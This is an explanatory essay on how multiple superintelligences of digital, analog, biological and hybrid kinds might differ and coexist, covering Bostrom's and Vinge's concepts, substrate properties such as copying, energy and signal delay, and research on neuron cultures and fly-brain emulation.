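# Many superintelligences of different kinds: how digital, biological and hybrid systems might coexist and develop

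## What would a world of many superintelligences consist of?

A superintelligence is a system, which may be one mind or an organised group, that far exceeds the best human performance in nearly all cognitive work. A world could contain many superintelligences that run on different materials, think at different speeds and need different things to keep going. Some might be programs on digital chips, some might be living nerve tissue, and others might be people joined so closely to machines that neither could think the same way alone. No such world exists, and the more familiar picture is of a single superintelligence, usually a computer program, arriving in a world that otherwise contains only people. Writers have discussed parts of the idea of many superintelligences since at least the early 1990s, and the questions it raises about rivalry, trade and survival overlap with much older ones in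 ecology, economics and game theory.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom did most to fix the meaning of "superintelligence". *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defines it as an intellect much smarter than the best human minds in almost every field, including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skill. Bostrom deliberately left open what it is made of, so it could be a digital computer, a set of networked computers or cultured brain tissue. He excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they can do tasks that no individual could, they are worse than a single brain at many others. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

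### Three ways to exceed human intelligence

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom divided the concept according to how a system outdoes people. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. His example, which Milan quotes in *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024), is a whole brain emulation: software that reproduces the workings of a brain closely enough to think as the brain would. Running at ten thousand times human speed, it could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it would get through about a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. Bostrom adds that the slower of these two minds could watch a dropped teacup fall for several hours. (For a drop of one metre the arithmetic gives about an hour and a quarter, which is still plenty of time to order a new cup.)

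A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together perform far better than any one of them. *Superintelligence 5*, a summary of Bostrom's chapter for an online reading group, notes that such a system does best on work that splits into parts, and that it improves when it gains members or organises them better. Corporations are the nearest thing today. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* points out that a company can design every part of a smartphone because the job breaks down into pieces that one person can handle. But every existing group falls well short of Bostrom's definition, given in EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence*, which requires the whole to vastly outperform every current cognitive system across many very general domains. Several million copies of a capable research program might qualify if they worked together well enough to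 outdo all of present-day science. A group can therefore count as a superintelligence under the 2014 scheme, although the 1998 definition required an intellect.

The remaining form, quality superintelligence, is a mind at least as fast as a human one that can do intellectual work people cannot do in practice. The only examples are analogies, such as the gap between a person and a dog. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would reach a human insight even after a thousand years of dog thought. He called mere speed "weak superhumanity" and kept "strong superhumanity" for a difference in quality. This form is also the hardest to define because, unlike with speed, there is no settled meaning for a tenfold gain in quality.

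*Superintelligence 5* reports Bostrom's view that each form of superintelligence has its own "direct reach", the tasks it handles well at once, but that all have the same "indirect reach", since any of them could eventually build the others. If he is right, a world that began with only fast minds, or only large collectives, could later contain the other forms too. The summary also suggests that one fast mind could match a comparable collective at anything, because it would lose nothing to communication between members. A collective might still have an advantage because its members know different things and approach problems differently, though a fast mind could perhaps try those approaches one after another.

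### Material and organisation

A superintelligence's speed and quality don't determine its substrate, the physical material that carries out its computation. Digital chips represent information as discrete symbols, in practice zeros and ones. Analog circuits represent numbers directly as continuous quantities, such as voltages. Biological minds compute with living neurons. In a hybrid system, the thinking depends on parts made of different substrates, as it would in a brain tightly coupled to an artificial network.

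A system's organisation is separate from its substrate. A single mind has one memory and one set of aims. A network has distinct members that work under some common direction. A swarm consists of many separately acting agents whose joint behaviour comes from their interaction, with little or no central direction. A crowd of people can have the same organisation as a crowd of software agents, even though they share no material. A mind's origin does not determine its substrate either. For example, a brain emulation is a digital system whose design comes from biology.

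In the table, "now" means that a weak version exists. The superintelligent version of every entry is hypothetical. A cell with only "hypothetical" means that even a weak version has no well-known working example.

| Substrate | Single mind | Network | Swarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital | Now: a large language model | Now: AI agents under a program that hands out the work | Now: independent AI agents meeting on a shared platform |
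| Analog | Now: small neural networks on analog chips | Hypothetical | Hypothetical |
| Biological | Now: a human brain; small cultures of living neurons | Now: a company | Now: a crowd; an ant colony |
| Hybrid | Now: a person with a brain implant | Now: a team of people and AI agents | Now: the Internet together with its users |

"Weak" covers a wide range. A current language model does professional work in many fields, while analog chips and cultured neurons handle narrow tasks. The columns also overlap. Vinge expected a strongly superhuman intelligence to be a "Society of Mind", AI researcher Marvin Minsky's term for a mind made up of simpler agents. Such an intelligence would be a single mind from the outside and a network on the inside. Vinge also mentioned in passing a possible rule for telling one self from another by the bandwidth of the connection between them. By that rule, a person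 typing questions to a program is a separate mind from the program, but a brain that exchanges signals with a machine as freely as its own halves do with each other forms a single mind with it. The rule gives no sharp cut-off, but it explains why a hybrid mind and a mixed team belong in different columns.

### One authority or several

A world with many minds can still be ruled by a single power. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, used "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain, including taxation and territory. A superintelligent machine without rivals would be a singleton, as would a world dictatorship or a democratic world republic. Bostrom also counts a set of values, if all advanced cultures came to share it, or a moral code that spread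 because its followers favored one another.

A multipolar world is one in which several powerful agents persist and none can impose its will on all the others. Two hostile machines would be enough to make one. LessWrong's *Multipolar Scenarios* defines the term more loosely, as a world that no single AI or agent takes over. Even a billion superintelligences would form a singleton if one binding agreement covered them all, since, as Bostrom stresses, a singleton can contain many different independent agents with their own goals. A world government on Earth would not be a singleton if there were independent space colonies within reach, but several singletons could exist in one universe if they were too far apart to affect each other.

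A variety of superintelligences could therefore exist under either arrangement. Bostrom even imagines a machine singleton that uses evolutionary algorithms to create diversity within itself because the diversity serves its ends. The two arrangements differ in whether a higher authority can limit competition among the superintelligences.

### Why an ecology

Two natural descriptions of such a world, as a market and as a society, start from agents who make choices. In a market they exchange things under contracts, and in a society they also follow norms and hold offices. An ecologist starts from populations: how many there are of each kind, what each kind needs, how quickly it reproduces and which other kinds it relies on.

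Contracts between different kinds of minds leave out facts such as how fast each kind multiplies and what it needs to survive. Suppose one kind can copy itself in an hour while another takes twenty years to grow up. Even if both honoured every agreement they signed, the faster copier could end up a million times as numerous. Each kind also has a niche, the resources and conditions it depends on. Digital systems need chips, electricity and cooling, while living neurons need oxygen, nutrients and a narrow range of temperatures. The two would compete for energy and land but hardly for sugar. Some of the most important dependencies would not be covered by any contract. For example, a biological mind needs a breathable atmosphere, which digital minds have no use for and may never have agreed to maintain.

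Reproduction also matters because later systems may inherit traits from earlier ones, by copying, training or design, and so form a lineage. Traits that lead to more copying then become more common in the population, whether or not anybody wants them, a process biologists call selection.

Vinge (1996), in *Nature, Bloody in Tooth and Claw?*, argued that the usual image of evolution, where one creature succeeds through the death of another, is a poor guide to superhuman minds. He thought bacteria were a better model, because they pass genes across a very broad range of types, so a losing strain often contributes to later solutions. His other model was the business corporation, since firms compete mainly through knowledge and a failed firm's knowledge can survive elsewhere. He imagined a worldwide system of billions of nodes, many of them superhuman, that would combine into very large minds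 for hard problems and separate when smaller minds were more efficient.

Vinge found this comforting, but that seems only partly justified, because it assumes that the winners have a use for what the losers know. One of his own examples is the strictly anaerobic bacteria, which free oxygen drove from the open surface almost two billion years ago and which survive in places without air. In his 1993 paper he had already described a similar outcome for human-level minds, which might fill niches inside the machinery of larger minds and perhaps do nothing except process signals.

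The ecological description also has weak points. Superintelligences could presumably foresee a shortage, negotiate over it or redesign themselves to avoid it, which bacteria cannot do. Counting a population requires individuals that remain distinct long enough to be counted, and Vinge's merging and splitting minds would not. The description therefore still needs choices and contracts, in addition to populations and niches.

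### How the idea developed

Early discussion was about a single machine. In the 1960s, the mathematician I. J. Good, whom Vinge quotes, wrote about "an ultraintelligent machine" that would design even better machines. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build it by the end of the century.

Vinge's 1993 paper listed four routes to superhuman intelligence. Computers might become "awake" and superhuman. Large computer networks might do so together with their users. The interface between person and computer might become so close that the user counts as superhuman. Or biology might improve the human intellect itself. More than one of these routes could succeed, and the world would then contain different kinds of superintelligence. Vinge thought that amplifying people would very likely be easier than building AI from nothing, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems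 in producing humans. But by 2026, software on digital chips was well ahead of brain interfaces.

Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, started from a society of interacting rational agents, each able to help construct more intelligent successors. He argued that this society would soon move too fast for humans to comprehend its affairs. All of the agents were software, however. Hutter thought that physical and biological limits would probably keep drugs and genetic engineering from producing comparable runaway growth.

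*A World of Views* (Veitas and Weinbaum, 2014) describes a more mixed population, a network of humans, machines of varying autonomy, organisations made up of both, and possibly cyborgs and augmented apes or dolphins. Veitas and Weinbaum hold that interactions among these agents shape a society much more than the agents' own characteristics do. That is doubtful for minds on different substrates. If one mind thinks a million times faster than another, the difference in speed largely determines what interactions they can have.

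Two later books made the idea of many superintelligences more concrete, though again with digital systems. Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) described an economy of emulated human minds, and Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) proposed many specialised AI services in place of one general agent. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) called the idea of a single titanic mind "almost certainly wrong". They draw on Agüera y Arcas's book *What Is Intelligence?* (2025) and expect the next leap to come from mixed societies of people and AI agents. Their case relies heavily on a reading of history in which language, writing and bureaucracy each raised intelligence by linking minds together. Even if that reading is right, it concerns creatures that could not copy themselves or merge.

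### Reasoning about minds nobody has observed

Vinge admitted that he had "only analogies to point to", chiefly the rise of humankind, for what would follow the arrival of superhuman minds. Veitas and Weinbaum said that any society of superintelligent agents belonged to "the realm of pure speculation".

We can be more confident about some things. The speed of light limits communication for every mind, whether digital, biological or hybrid. A theorem of game theory or population biology holds for anything that meets its assumptions, however intelligent. The difficulty is usually in knowing whether the assumptions hold. For example, many results about bargaining assume a fixed set of players with settled preferences, and it isn't obvious that they apply to a player that can copy itself overnight or merge with a rival.

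Experiments on present AI agents are evidence about those agents, nearly all of which are digital, learned from human writing and work for human owners. A finding carries over to a more capable successor only if the successor still has the trait that produced it, and there is even less reason to extend it to a mind made of cultured tissue. Biology and history can suggest mechanisms to look for, such as the exchange of genes between bacteria. They are much less useful for estimating probabilities, because as far as we know a species has risen to dominate its planet only once. Predicted dates probably deserve the least trust. Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would probably be built in the twentieth century, and none was. Vinge said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030, and that period has not yet ended.

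Observing such a world directly might reveal less than one would hope. Hutter points out that information in its most compressed form is indistinguishable from random noise, and that a highly intelligent society would have good reasons to compress what it stores. Its members might slow down and explain themselves to outsiders for a while. After that, he expects, outsiders could still measure coarse statistical and thermodynamic properties, such as the society's heat output, but would probably no longer connect them with intelligence.

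## How do digital, analog, biological and hybrid minds differ?

Two equally capable minds could differ in how fast they think, how much power they use, whether they can be copied and what survives if their hardware is destroyed. These differences come largely from what the minds are made of, and they affect what one kind of mind can offer another or take from it. The largest difference is whether a mind's knowledge can be moved to a new machine.

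### Mortal and immortal computation

A neural network, artificial or living, stores what it has learned in the strengths of the connections between its units. In a digital network these strengths, or weights, are exact numbers in a file. Any suitable machine that loads the file will behave the same way, so the knowledge can outlast the machine. In 2022 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, called this "immortal" computation, and used "mortal" for computation in which the knowledge is lost when the hardware fails.

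In *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation*, Kleiner (2024) attributes this property of digital machines to the instruction set, a fixed list of the operations a type of processor can perform. A program is a series of those operations, so the same program runs on any processor that can perform everything on the list, even if the processors differ in size, speed and internal layout. In Kleiner's formal definition, a computation is immortal if and only if some class of reference computations yields it by chaining and combination. Every other computation is mortal. Kleiner notes that nobody yet has a constructive definition of mortal computation, one that would describe what it is rather than what it isn't.

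Analog computing could save a great deal of energy. In an analog chip, a voltage across a resistor produces a current equal to the voltage times the conductance, and currents that meet in a wire add up. These physical effects perform multiplication and addition, the operations a neural network needs most, whereas a digital chip has to switch many transistors for each multiplication. But no two analog chips are exactly alike. According to *A Review of Neuroscience-Inspired Machine Learning* (2024), a network can learn to compensate for the quirks of its own chip, but what it learns then fits only that chip.

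Analog chips need their own learning methods. Backpropagation, the standard way to train digital networks, works backwards through the network and requires an accurate description of what each part computed, which nobody has for a chip full of small irregularities. Forward-only methods instead adjust the connections using signals that travel in the normal direction. *The Predictive Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2023) presents one, which would also avoid the conversion to digital form that the backward pass requires on an analog chip. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (2023), Hinton concedes that backpropagation scales much better than any procedure yet found for analog hardware.

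An analog system isn't necessarily mortal in Hinton's sense. An engineer can train weights digitally and then write them onto an analog chip, keeping the digital copy as a backup. The chip's knowledge becomes mortal when the chip learns to exploit its own physical quirks. Brains can only learn this way, so every biological mind so far has been mortal in this sense.

It is less clear that a mortal mind has to stay mortal. Kleiner distinguishes two readings of Hinton. On the first, a mortal computation is an ordinary computation whose details outsiders happen not to know, so a good enough scan could recover them. Whole brain emulation would work this way. On the second, the hardware does something beyond ordinary digital computation, which a scan might not capture. Nobody knows which reading fits the human brain.

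### Copying and pooled learning

Anyone with the weights and a spare machine can copy a digital mind, and the copies can then learn together. Suppose N identical copies each study different data. Copy number i works out a change Δᵢ to the shared weights w. The copies exchange their proposals, and all of them move to the average:

w + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_N) / N

Copies of a digital model can each train on different data and then share what they learned, so that they become identical again. Developers already train large models across many chips in this way. Hinton says this is why chatbots such as GPT-4 can learn thousands of times more than any one person.

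Two mortal machines can't do this, because a connection in one may have no counterpart in the other, and any counterpart does a different job. Instead, the older machine has to teach the younger one, which adjusts itself until it produces similar outputs. Hinton calls this "a slow and painful process". Biological minds have the same difficulty, and a new brain starts with none of what its parents learned.

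*On Occlusions in Video Action Detection* (2024) speculates that if a small seed could hold all of a network's knowledge, new hardware could grow the network from copies of the seed, much as an animal grows from one cell. The analogy is weak on the transfer of knowledge, because a fertilised egg carries the plan for a brain but almost nothing of what the parents learned.

Copies of the same network can pool what they learn by averaging their weights, but digital minds of different designs would have to teach each other through their outputs, as people do. In a list reprinted in AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, Bostrom similarly warns that direct transfer of memories needs a standard format, which he did not expect the first brain emulations to have. An emulation might therefore be easy to copy but still have to share what it knows in words. A world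 of many rival digital lineages would have many separate pools of knowledge.

The same stored file gives a digital mind its long life. In the University of Bristol's 2025 *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*, Hinton said that such a mind can survive the total destruction of its hardware as long as someone has kept its connection strengths. Calling it "immortal" is an overstatement, because somebody must also maintain a compatible machine and pay for the electricity. Chips wear out, but their owner can replace them and reload the mind. Living tissue, unlike most chips, repairs some damage by itself, but healing does not restore memories stored in the lost connections. A brain also tires after a few hours of work and begins to decline permanently after a few decades.

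### Energy

The human brain runs on roughly 20 watts, and *On Occlusions in Video Action Detection* takes 25 watts as the ceiling for a brain-like machine of similar intelligence. Nvidia rates its H100, a chip it introduced in 2022 for training and running AI models, at up to 700 watts. One such chip draws as much power as 35 brains at its maximum, and a large model needs many chips. This comparison somewhat overstates the chips' disadvantage, since one group of them can answer many people at once.

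Computers use much of their electricity to move data. *On the spatiotemporal behavior in biology-mimicking computing systems* (2020) puts the share used for computing at only about 20 percent. A brain avoids much of this data movement because its connections both store and process information, and analog computers are designed to do the same.

Living matter may be even more energy-efficient at the molecular level. *Life's Energy and Information* cites estimates that protein synthesis runs fairly close to the Landauer limit, the least energy that physics allows for erasing one bit, and is many orders of magnitude more efficient than a modern computer. Those estimates are for cells assembling proteins, which is very different from thinking, and they depend on what counts as processing a bit. They do suggest that present chips use far more energy than the physical minimum, so the digital disadvantage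 could shrink.

Comparisons of running power also leave out the energy used for learning. A human brain running at 20 watts for twenty years uses about 3,500 kilowatt-hours, and every new brain has to use that much again. Training a large digital model takes far more energy, but it happens once, however many copies then run. Mortal hardware looks most attractive where each mind needs its own experience anyway and will run for a long time. Where a million places need the same expertise, the digital model may take less training energy per copy.

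### How much can a mind get across?

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that people act on information at about 10 bits per second, where one bit is the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. A very good typist, for example, types 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second.

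Finger speed doesn't seem to limit the typist. In blindfold speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. One record holder took in the cube's position (65 bits) in about 5.5 seconds, or roughly 12 bits per second, with little need for movement. Other activities in Zheng and Meister's survey range from about 5 bits per second for memorising binary digits to 39 for speech and as many as 50 for recognising objects, so ten bits per second is an order-of-magnitude estimate. The senses gather about a billion bits per second, a hundred million times more, and Zheng and Meister regard this gap as unexplained.

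Identical digital copies have nothing like this bottleneck. In an interview quoted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, Hinton says that copies with a trillion connections exchange about a trillion bits when they average their weights. A data-centre link of 100 gigabits per second carries that in ten seconds, while a channel of 10 bits per second would take about 3,200 years. This comparison somewhat overstates the machines' advantage, because a bit in a sentence can convey more than a bit in a weight update. When people share a language and a history, a few words can remind the listener of much that they already know.

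How long a person would need to pass on everything in their head by talking depends on how much the brain stores, and estimates of that vary widely. Bostrom cites an estimate that an adult brain stores about a billion bits, which would take three years of non-stop talking to convey. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* reports an upper bound on capacity of about 10¹⁴ synapses times 5 bits each, which would take 1.6 million years. Both times assume that the speaker can put everything they know into words, but nobody can fully do that for skills such as riding a bicycle.

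Zheng and Meister's work implies that people would communicate through a brain implant at the same 10 bits per second as without one, according to Caltech's *Thinking Slowly*. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, gives a reason by separating how much neural activity an interface can record, how many distinct brain states a decoder can find in the recording, and how much the person selects and confirms as a message. More electrodes increase the amount recorded and can improve the decoding, but the person still has to decide what to say. A speech implant, for instance, must distinguish the words its user means to say from words the user is silently reading or holding back.

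Jiang accepts that implants can bring real gains, especially where they bypass damaged nerves, and considers it an open empirical question whether a faster inner stream of thought exists. It is therefore only a hypothesis that every hybrid mind would be permanently limited to 10 bits per second. The evidence covers a wide range of tasks, but all the measurements come from people using ordinary bodies.

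Sending information into a brain has limits as well. Jiang considers copying the brain activity of one pianist into another person. The pattern would have to match the recipient's hands, muscles, senses and past experience, and it almost certainly wouldn't. Analog chips have the same problem with each other's weights. A hybrid mind can therefore back up only its digital part, and its biological part remains mortal. It can be very fast at tasks the machine does alone, but it slows down whenever the machine has to wait for the brain. Hutter expects the artificial part to keep growing until the biological part becomes superfluous, which would make the hybrid effectively a digital mind.

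### Signal delay and size

Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while the processor Bostrom compared them with ticks two billion times a second, or ten million times as often. A digital brain would not be ten million times faster, because one tick does far less than one neuron. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, from If Anyone Builds It, allows a thousand consecutive transistor steps for each neural spike and still calculates a speed 10,000 times that of human thought. That figure leaves out the computation involved in working out whether a neuron should fire, so it is more useful as an indication of what the hardware permits than as a forecast.

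Faster thinking limits a mind's size. Végh and Berki (2022) point out in *On the Role of Speed in Technological and Biological Information Transfer* that information in any computer, living or technological, needs a material carrier and cannot travel faster than that carrier. Suppose that a signal must cross a mind and return within one thinking step of t seconds. At speed v, the signal travels a distance of vt in that time. The round trip is twice the mind's width, so the width can be at most vt/2.

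| Signal | One thinking step | Greatest width |
|---|---|---|
| Nerve fibre, 100 m per second | 10 milliseconds | 0.5 m |
| Light | 10 milliseconds | 1,500 km |
| Light | 1 microsecond | 150 m |
| Light | 10 nanoseconds | 1.5 m |

Signals in optical fibre travel at about two thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum, so the widths for light shrink by a third. Brains may already have faced this limit. Jiang notes that mammalian brains grew several thousandfold in volume over evolution while their rhythms hardly changed, and that a few thick, fast nerve fibres may make up for the extra distance.

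The last two rows of the table correspond to minds that Bostrom imagined. If a brain whose parts need to exchange signals every 10 milliseconds is emulated at ten thousand times human speed, the parts must exchange signals every microsecond, and the whole mind has to fit into a large building. At a million times human speed, it has to fit into a wardrobe. Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, adds that a compact machine is easy to supply with energy but hard to cool, while a spread-out one is easier to cool but has longer signal delays. He also estimates that a solid ball of diamond would give way under its own gravity at a radius of about 9,760 km. A signal would take 0.13 seconds to cross a mind of that size and return, so the mind as a whole could hardly react faster than a person does.

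A fast mind must be small or consist of parts that do most of their thinking alone. A message to the far side of the Earth and its reply take at least 0.13 seconds. That delay would feel like 22 minutes to a mind running ten thousand times faster than ours, and like a day and a half to one running a million times faster. A distant part would get very little done if it had to wait for approval before every step.

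The parts could still remain one agent with shared aims, because the calculation applies only to thoughts that need the whole mind at once. A purpose may change slowly or never, and the parts can share it from the start. Bostrom describes a "copy clan", a group of nearly identical programs with one goal, and a billion copies that update each other every hour. Slow coordination might be enough for them to act as one.

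The forum essay *Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence* gives a reason to doubt that a large group of fast minds would keep a single purpose. When news took months to travel between human groups, new ideas arose locally much faster than they could spread, and languages split into dialects. For minds running at a million times human speed, one hour between updates is 114 years of experience, and human groups have diverged greatly in less time. Copies of one mind might avoid this by checking their goals against a stored original, which no human colony could do, but copies that keep learning will also change. The speed of light prevents a large, fast mind from thinking as a unit, but a large, fast group might still keep a single purpose if its members' goals are stable enough between messages.

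### A speed-up from inside and outside

Hutter places his society of software minds in a simulated world and gives it more and more computing power. If the extra power speeds up the minds and their surroundings equally, the inhabitants notice nothing, because their clocks, conversations and seasons all speed up together. They would notice a difference only if they could see the physical world, where everything would seem to slow down, including people, though people would seem no less intelligent. Outside observers could follow the society by recording it and studying it in slow motion, until their equipment could no longer keep up.

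A mind that speeds up while its environment does not can notice the change, because it has more time to think about each observation but gets fewer observations per hour of thought. A fast digital mind studying anything physical would usually be in this position. At ten thousand times human speed, it would wait 27 subjective years for a one-day experiment on living cells. The society could also use its new computing power to add members. No individual would then think faster, but the society as a whole might produce more inventions per year.

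Hutter also discusses an extreme case that goes back to the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose computing speed doubles after every two years of research, and the researchers are programs running on the computers they improve. The first doubling takes two calendar years, the next takes one, then six months, and so on. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 4, so the researchers would experience an endless future within four calendar years. Hutter thinks the laws of physics will probably prevent this in the strict sense.

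Signal delay also limits the uniform speed-up, because extra computing power does not make light travel faster. Unless the hardware shrank as quickly as it sped up, members on distant machines would notice the change, because replies would take longer and longer by their own clocks, as if the machines were moving further apart.

### The four kinds compared

In the table, "analog" means a machine whose learning has adapted to its own hardware. The entries for superhuman speed and analog energy savings are possibilities. The widths assume the 10-millisecond step.

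| Property | Digital | Analog | Biological | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Exact, given the weights and a spare machine | No direct copy | No direct copy; offspring start untrained | Machine part only |
| Speed | Perhaps 10,000 times human or more | Potentially fast; no firm figure | Neurons fire up to about 200 times a second | Fast until it waits for the brain |
| Power | Up to 700 watts for one H100 chip | Potentially far lower than digital | About 20 watts for a human brain | Brain and machine together |
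| Communication | About a trillion bits per exchange between large identical copies | Through outputs | About 10 bits per second for a person | Perhaps still about 10 bits per second for the human part |
| Greatest width | 1,500 km | 1,500 km | 0.5 m | Depends on which parts must consult each other |
| Lifespan of knowledge | As long as someone keeps the weights and a machine to run them | The life of the device | The life of the brain | Differs between the parts |
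| Repair | New hardware and a reloaded file | Some relearning around faults | Partial healing; lost memories stay lost | Full for the machine part, partial for the brain |
| Passing on learning | Averaged weights between copies; teaching between different designs | Teaching by imitation | Teaching by speech, writing and example | File transfer for the machine part, teaching for the brain |

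## How far along are the non-digital and hybrid kinds?

In late 2026, no non-digital system except evolved brains was close to human-level general ability. Cultured neurons can steer through very simple games, the most complete simulation of a mapped adult brain is a simplified model of a fruit fly's, and brain implants restore speech at less than half its normal pace. Biological approaches have to wait for growth, since neurons take months to mature and children take about twenty years. Brain mapping is held back by cost, but much of that cost is for checking images, which software could take over.

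### Living neurons on a chip

Researchers grow neurons, often from human stem cells, on a chip covered with electrodes. When a neuron fires, the voltage around it changes briefly and the nearest electrode registers a spike. The chip sends information to the neurons by passing short pulses through chosen electrodes, which makes nearby neurons fire. The place and frequency of the pulses can represent, for example, the position of a ball.

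*A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (2025) distinguishes two ways to compute with such a culture. In reservoir computing, untrained neurons respond to a signal in a complicated way, and a conventional program learns to interpret the response. In closed-loop learning, the neurons' activity controls something and the result comes back to them as stimulation, so that their connections change. Only the closed-loop method tests whether the tissue learns. The experiment in *Encoding tactile stimuli for Braille recognition with organoids* was open-loop, so it did not test whether the organoids (small balls of brain-like tissue grown from stem cells) learned.

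The best-known closed-loop experiment is DishBrain. Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022), in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, connected cultures of about 800,000 mouse cells or a million human cells to a simplified version of Pong. Eight electrodes supplied the ball's position, and activity in other regions of the culture moved the paddle up or down. The culture received a short, regular burst of pulses after a hit and four seconds of random pulses after a miss. The design came from a theory that living networks change in ways that make their input more predictable, so random pulses should discourage the activity that preceded them.

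Kagan and colleagues ran 399 sessions, including controls, and compared the first five minutes of play with the next fifteen. Rallies became longer with both mouse and human neurons, but not with the controls, which included chips without cells, neurons that received no information about the ball, and a paddle driven by random noise. Neurons that received information about the ball but no feedback after a miss did not improve either.

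For the human cells, the improvement had a t statistic of 10.44 over 138 sessions. If each session counts as one before-and-after pair, the average gain was about 0.9 standard deviations, which is large by the usual conventions. But the sessions came from only 11 cultures, and part of the gain was recovery from a bad start, because the human cells began by playing worse than most of the controls. They still ended up ahead of every control group. The learning did not reliably last, and the cultures seemed to start again in each new session.

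The word "sentience" in the title started a dispute. Kagan and colleagues defined it as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. In a letter with 30 signatories, *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (2023), Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues described a widespread negative reaction among scientists. Kagan, Razi and colleagues replied in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience* (2023) that they had meant the word in a modest technical sense and that fewer than 9 percent of the responses were negative. They also suggested that future papers include glossaries. Most people understand sentience as the capacity to feel, which the experiment did not test. Kagan told Scientific American that the neurons showed no signs of consciousness.

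Cortical Labs, the Melbourne company behind DishBrain, has since developed the CL1, a box that keeps a culture alive and connects it to a computer. In *Embodied Neurocomputation*, Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues (2026) used 26 cultures to find out how best to stimulate the neurons. They tried about 1,300 combinations of pulse strength, frequency and timing over 4,000 hours. The task was to find food on a six-by-six grid. A signal indicated whether the smell of food was strongest to the left, ahead, or to the right or behind. The most active of three regions then determined whether the simulated animal turned left, went forward or turned right.

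With the best 1 percent of settings, the cultures chose the action that matched the signal 39 percent of the time in the first round and 53 percent in the fifth, compared with 33 percent by chance. With the best 10 percent of settings, the rate rose only from 35 to 42 percent. These figures probably overstate the cultures' performance somewhat, because Zhou and colleagues selected the settings by how well they scored. But different cultures also learned with the chosen settings, and chips without cells stayed at around 10 percent.

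The most promising finding is that the neurons need little practice. In Zhou and colleagues' test, the neurons scored 18 to 25 percent higher than a small digital learning program given the same number of steps, and the program needed at least four times as many rounds to catch up. Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures*, found a similar advantage in Pong. Neurons outperformed three digital learning methods over 70 rallies, but the digital methods overtook them after tens of thousands. A culture would need two days of non-stop play to complete ten thousand rallies, while computers can simulate them much faster and run many at once. The neurons' advantage therefore matters mainly where each attempt is slow or expensive. Both teams include Cortical Labs, which has an obvious interest in the result.

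Work on organoids has reached a similar stage. In *Goal-Directed Learning in Cortical Organoids*, Robbins, Schweiger and colleagues trained organoids made from mouse cells to balance a pole on a moving virtual cart. The organoids succeeded 46 percent of the time when the training adapted to their performance and 4.5 percent when it was random, according to UC Santa Cruz's *Brain organoids can be trained to solve a goal-directed task* (2026). Science News' *Clumps of mouse brain cells can learn to play a virtual game* reports that they did not keep the skill for long.

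Cortical Labs is already building data centres. Information Age's *This Melbourne data centre runs on human brain cells* reports 120 CL1 units in Melbourne and a demonstration in which neurons played the shooting game Doom. In August 2026 the company and its partners showed a rack of 20 units in Singapore. The Next Web's *A data centre rack running on living neurons* points out their announcement gave no benchmark, so outsiders can't tell how much work the rack does per watt. The Swiss company FinalSpark claims its living processors use about a million times less energy than digital chips, but the comparison means little without a task that both can do.

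Zhou and colleagues found that a CL1 uses a median of 22.7 watts to run its electronics and keep 100,000 to 200,000 neurons alive. A human brain uses about the same power for some 86 billion neurons. Larger cultures should need less power per neuron, because more neurons could share the same pumps and heaters, but they would need blood vessels or a substitute to supply the cells in the middle. The cells in a CL1 last only about six months. Bloomberg's *Human Brain Cells Run New Data Centers in Singapore, Melbourne* (2026) describes the technology as "years or decades away from challenging mainstream technology", and human-level general ability is much further off. Nobody has shown a culture using language or keeping a skill for long.

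### Copying a brain into software

The usual plan for a whole brain emulation has three steps. Researchers first preserve a brain, cut it into extremely thin slices and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software then traces every nerve fibre from slice to slice to produce a wiring map, or connectome, and people correct the software's mistakes. Finally, a computer simulates the neurons in the map.

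The simplest simulations treat each neuron as a leaky container that fires when it is full. Its voltage V follows

τ dV/dt = −(V − V₀) + I(t)

where V₀ is the resting voltage, τ sets how quickly the neuron leaks back to rest, and I(t) is the total input from other neurons, each weighted by the strength of its connection. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and resets. A wiring map shows which neurons connect and roughly how strongly, but it doesn't directly give τ, the threshold or the way connections change with experience.

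Researchers have come closest with the fruit fly, whose brain has about 140,000 neurons. The FlyWire consortium published a complete wiring map of an adult fly's brain in 2024. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu and colleagues (2024) used the map to simulate the whole brain with these leaky neurons. When they switched on the simulated neurons that detect sugar, the model correctly predicted which other neurons respond to taste and help start feeding. That is impressive for a model built mostly from anatomy, but as *Notable progress has been made in whole brain emulation* notes, the simulation has very simple neurons and no body. It also cannot learn, because its connections stay fixed.

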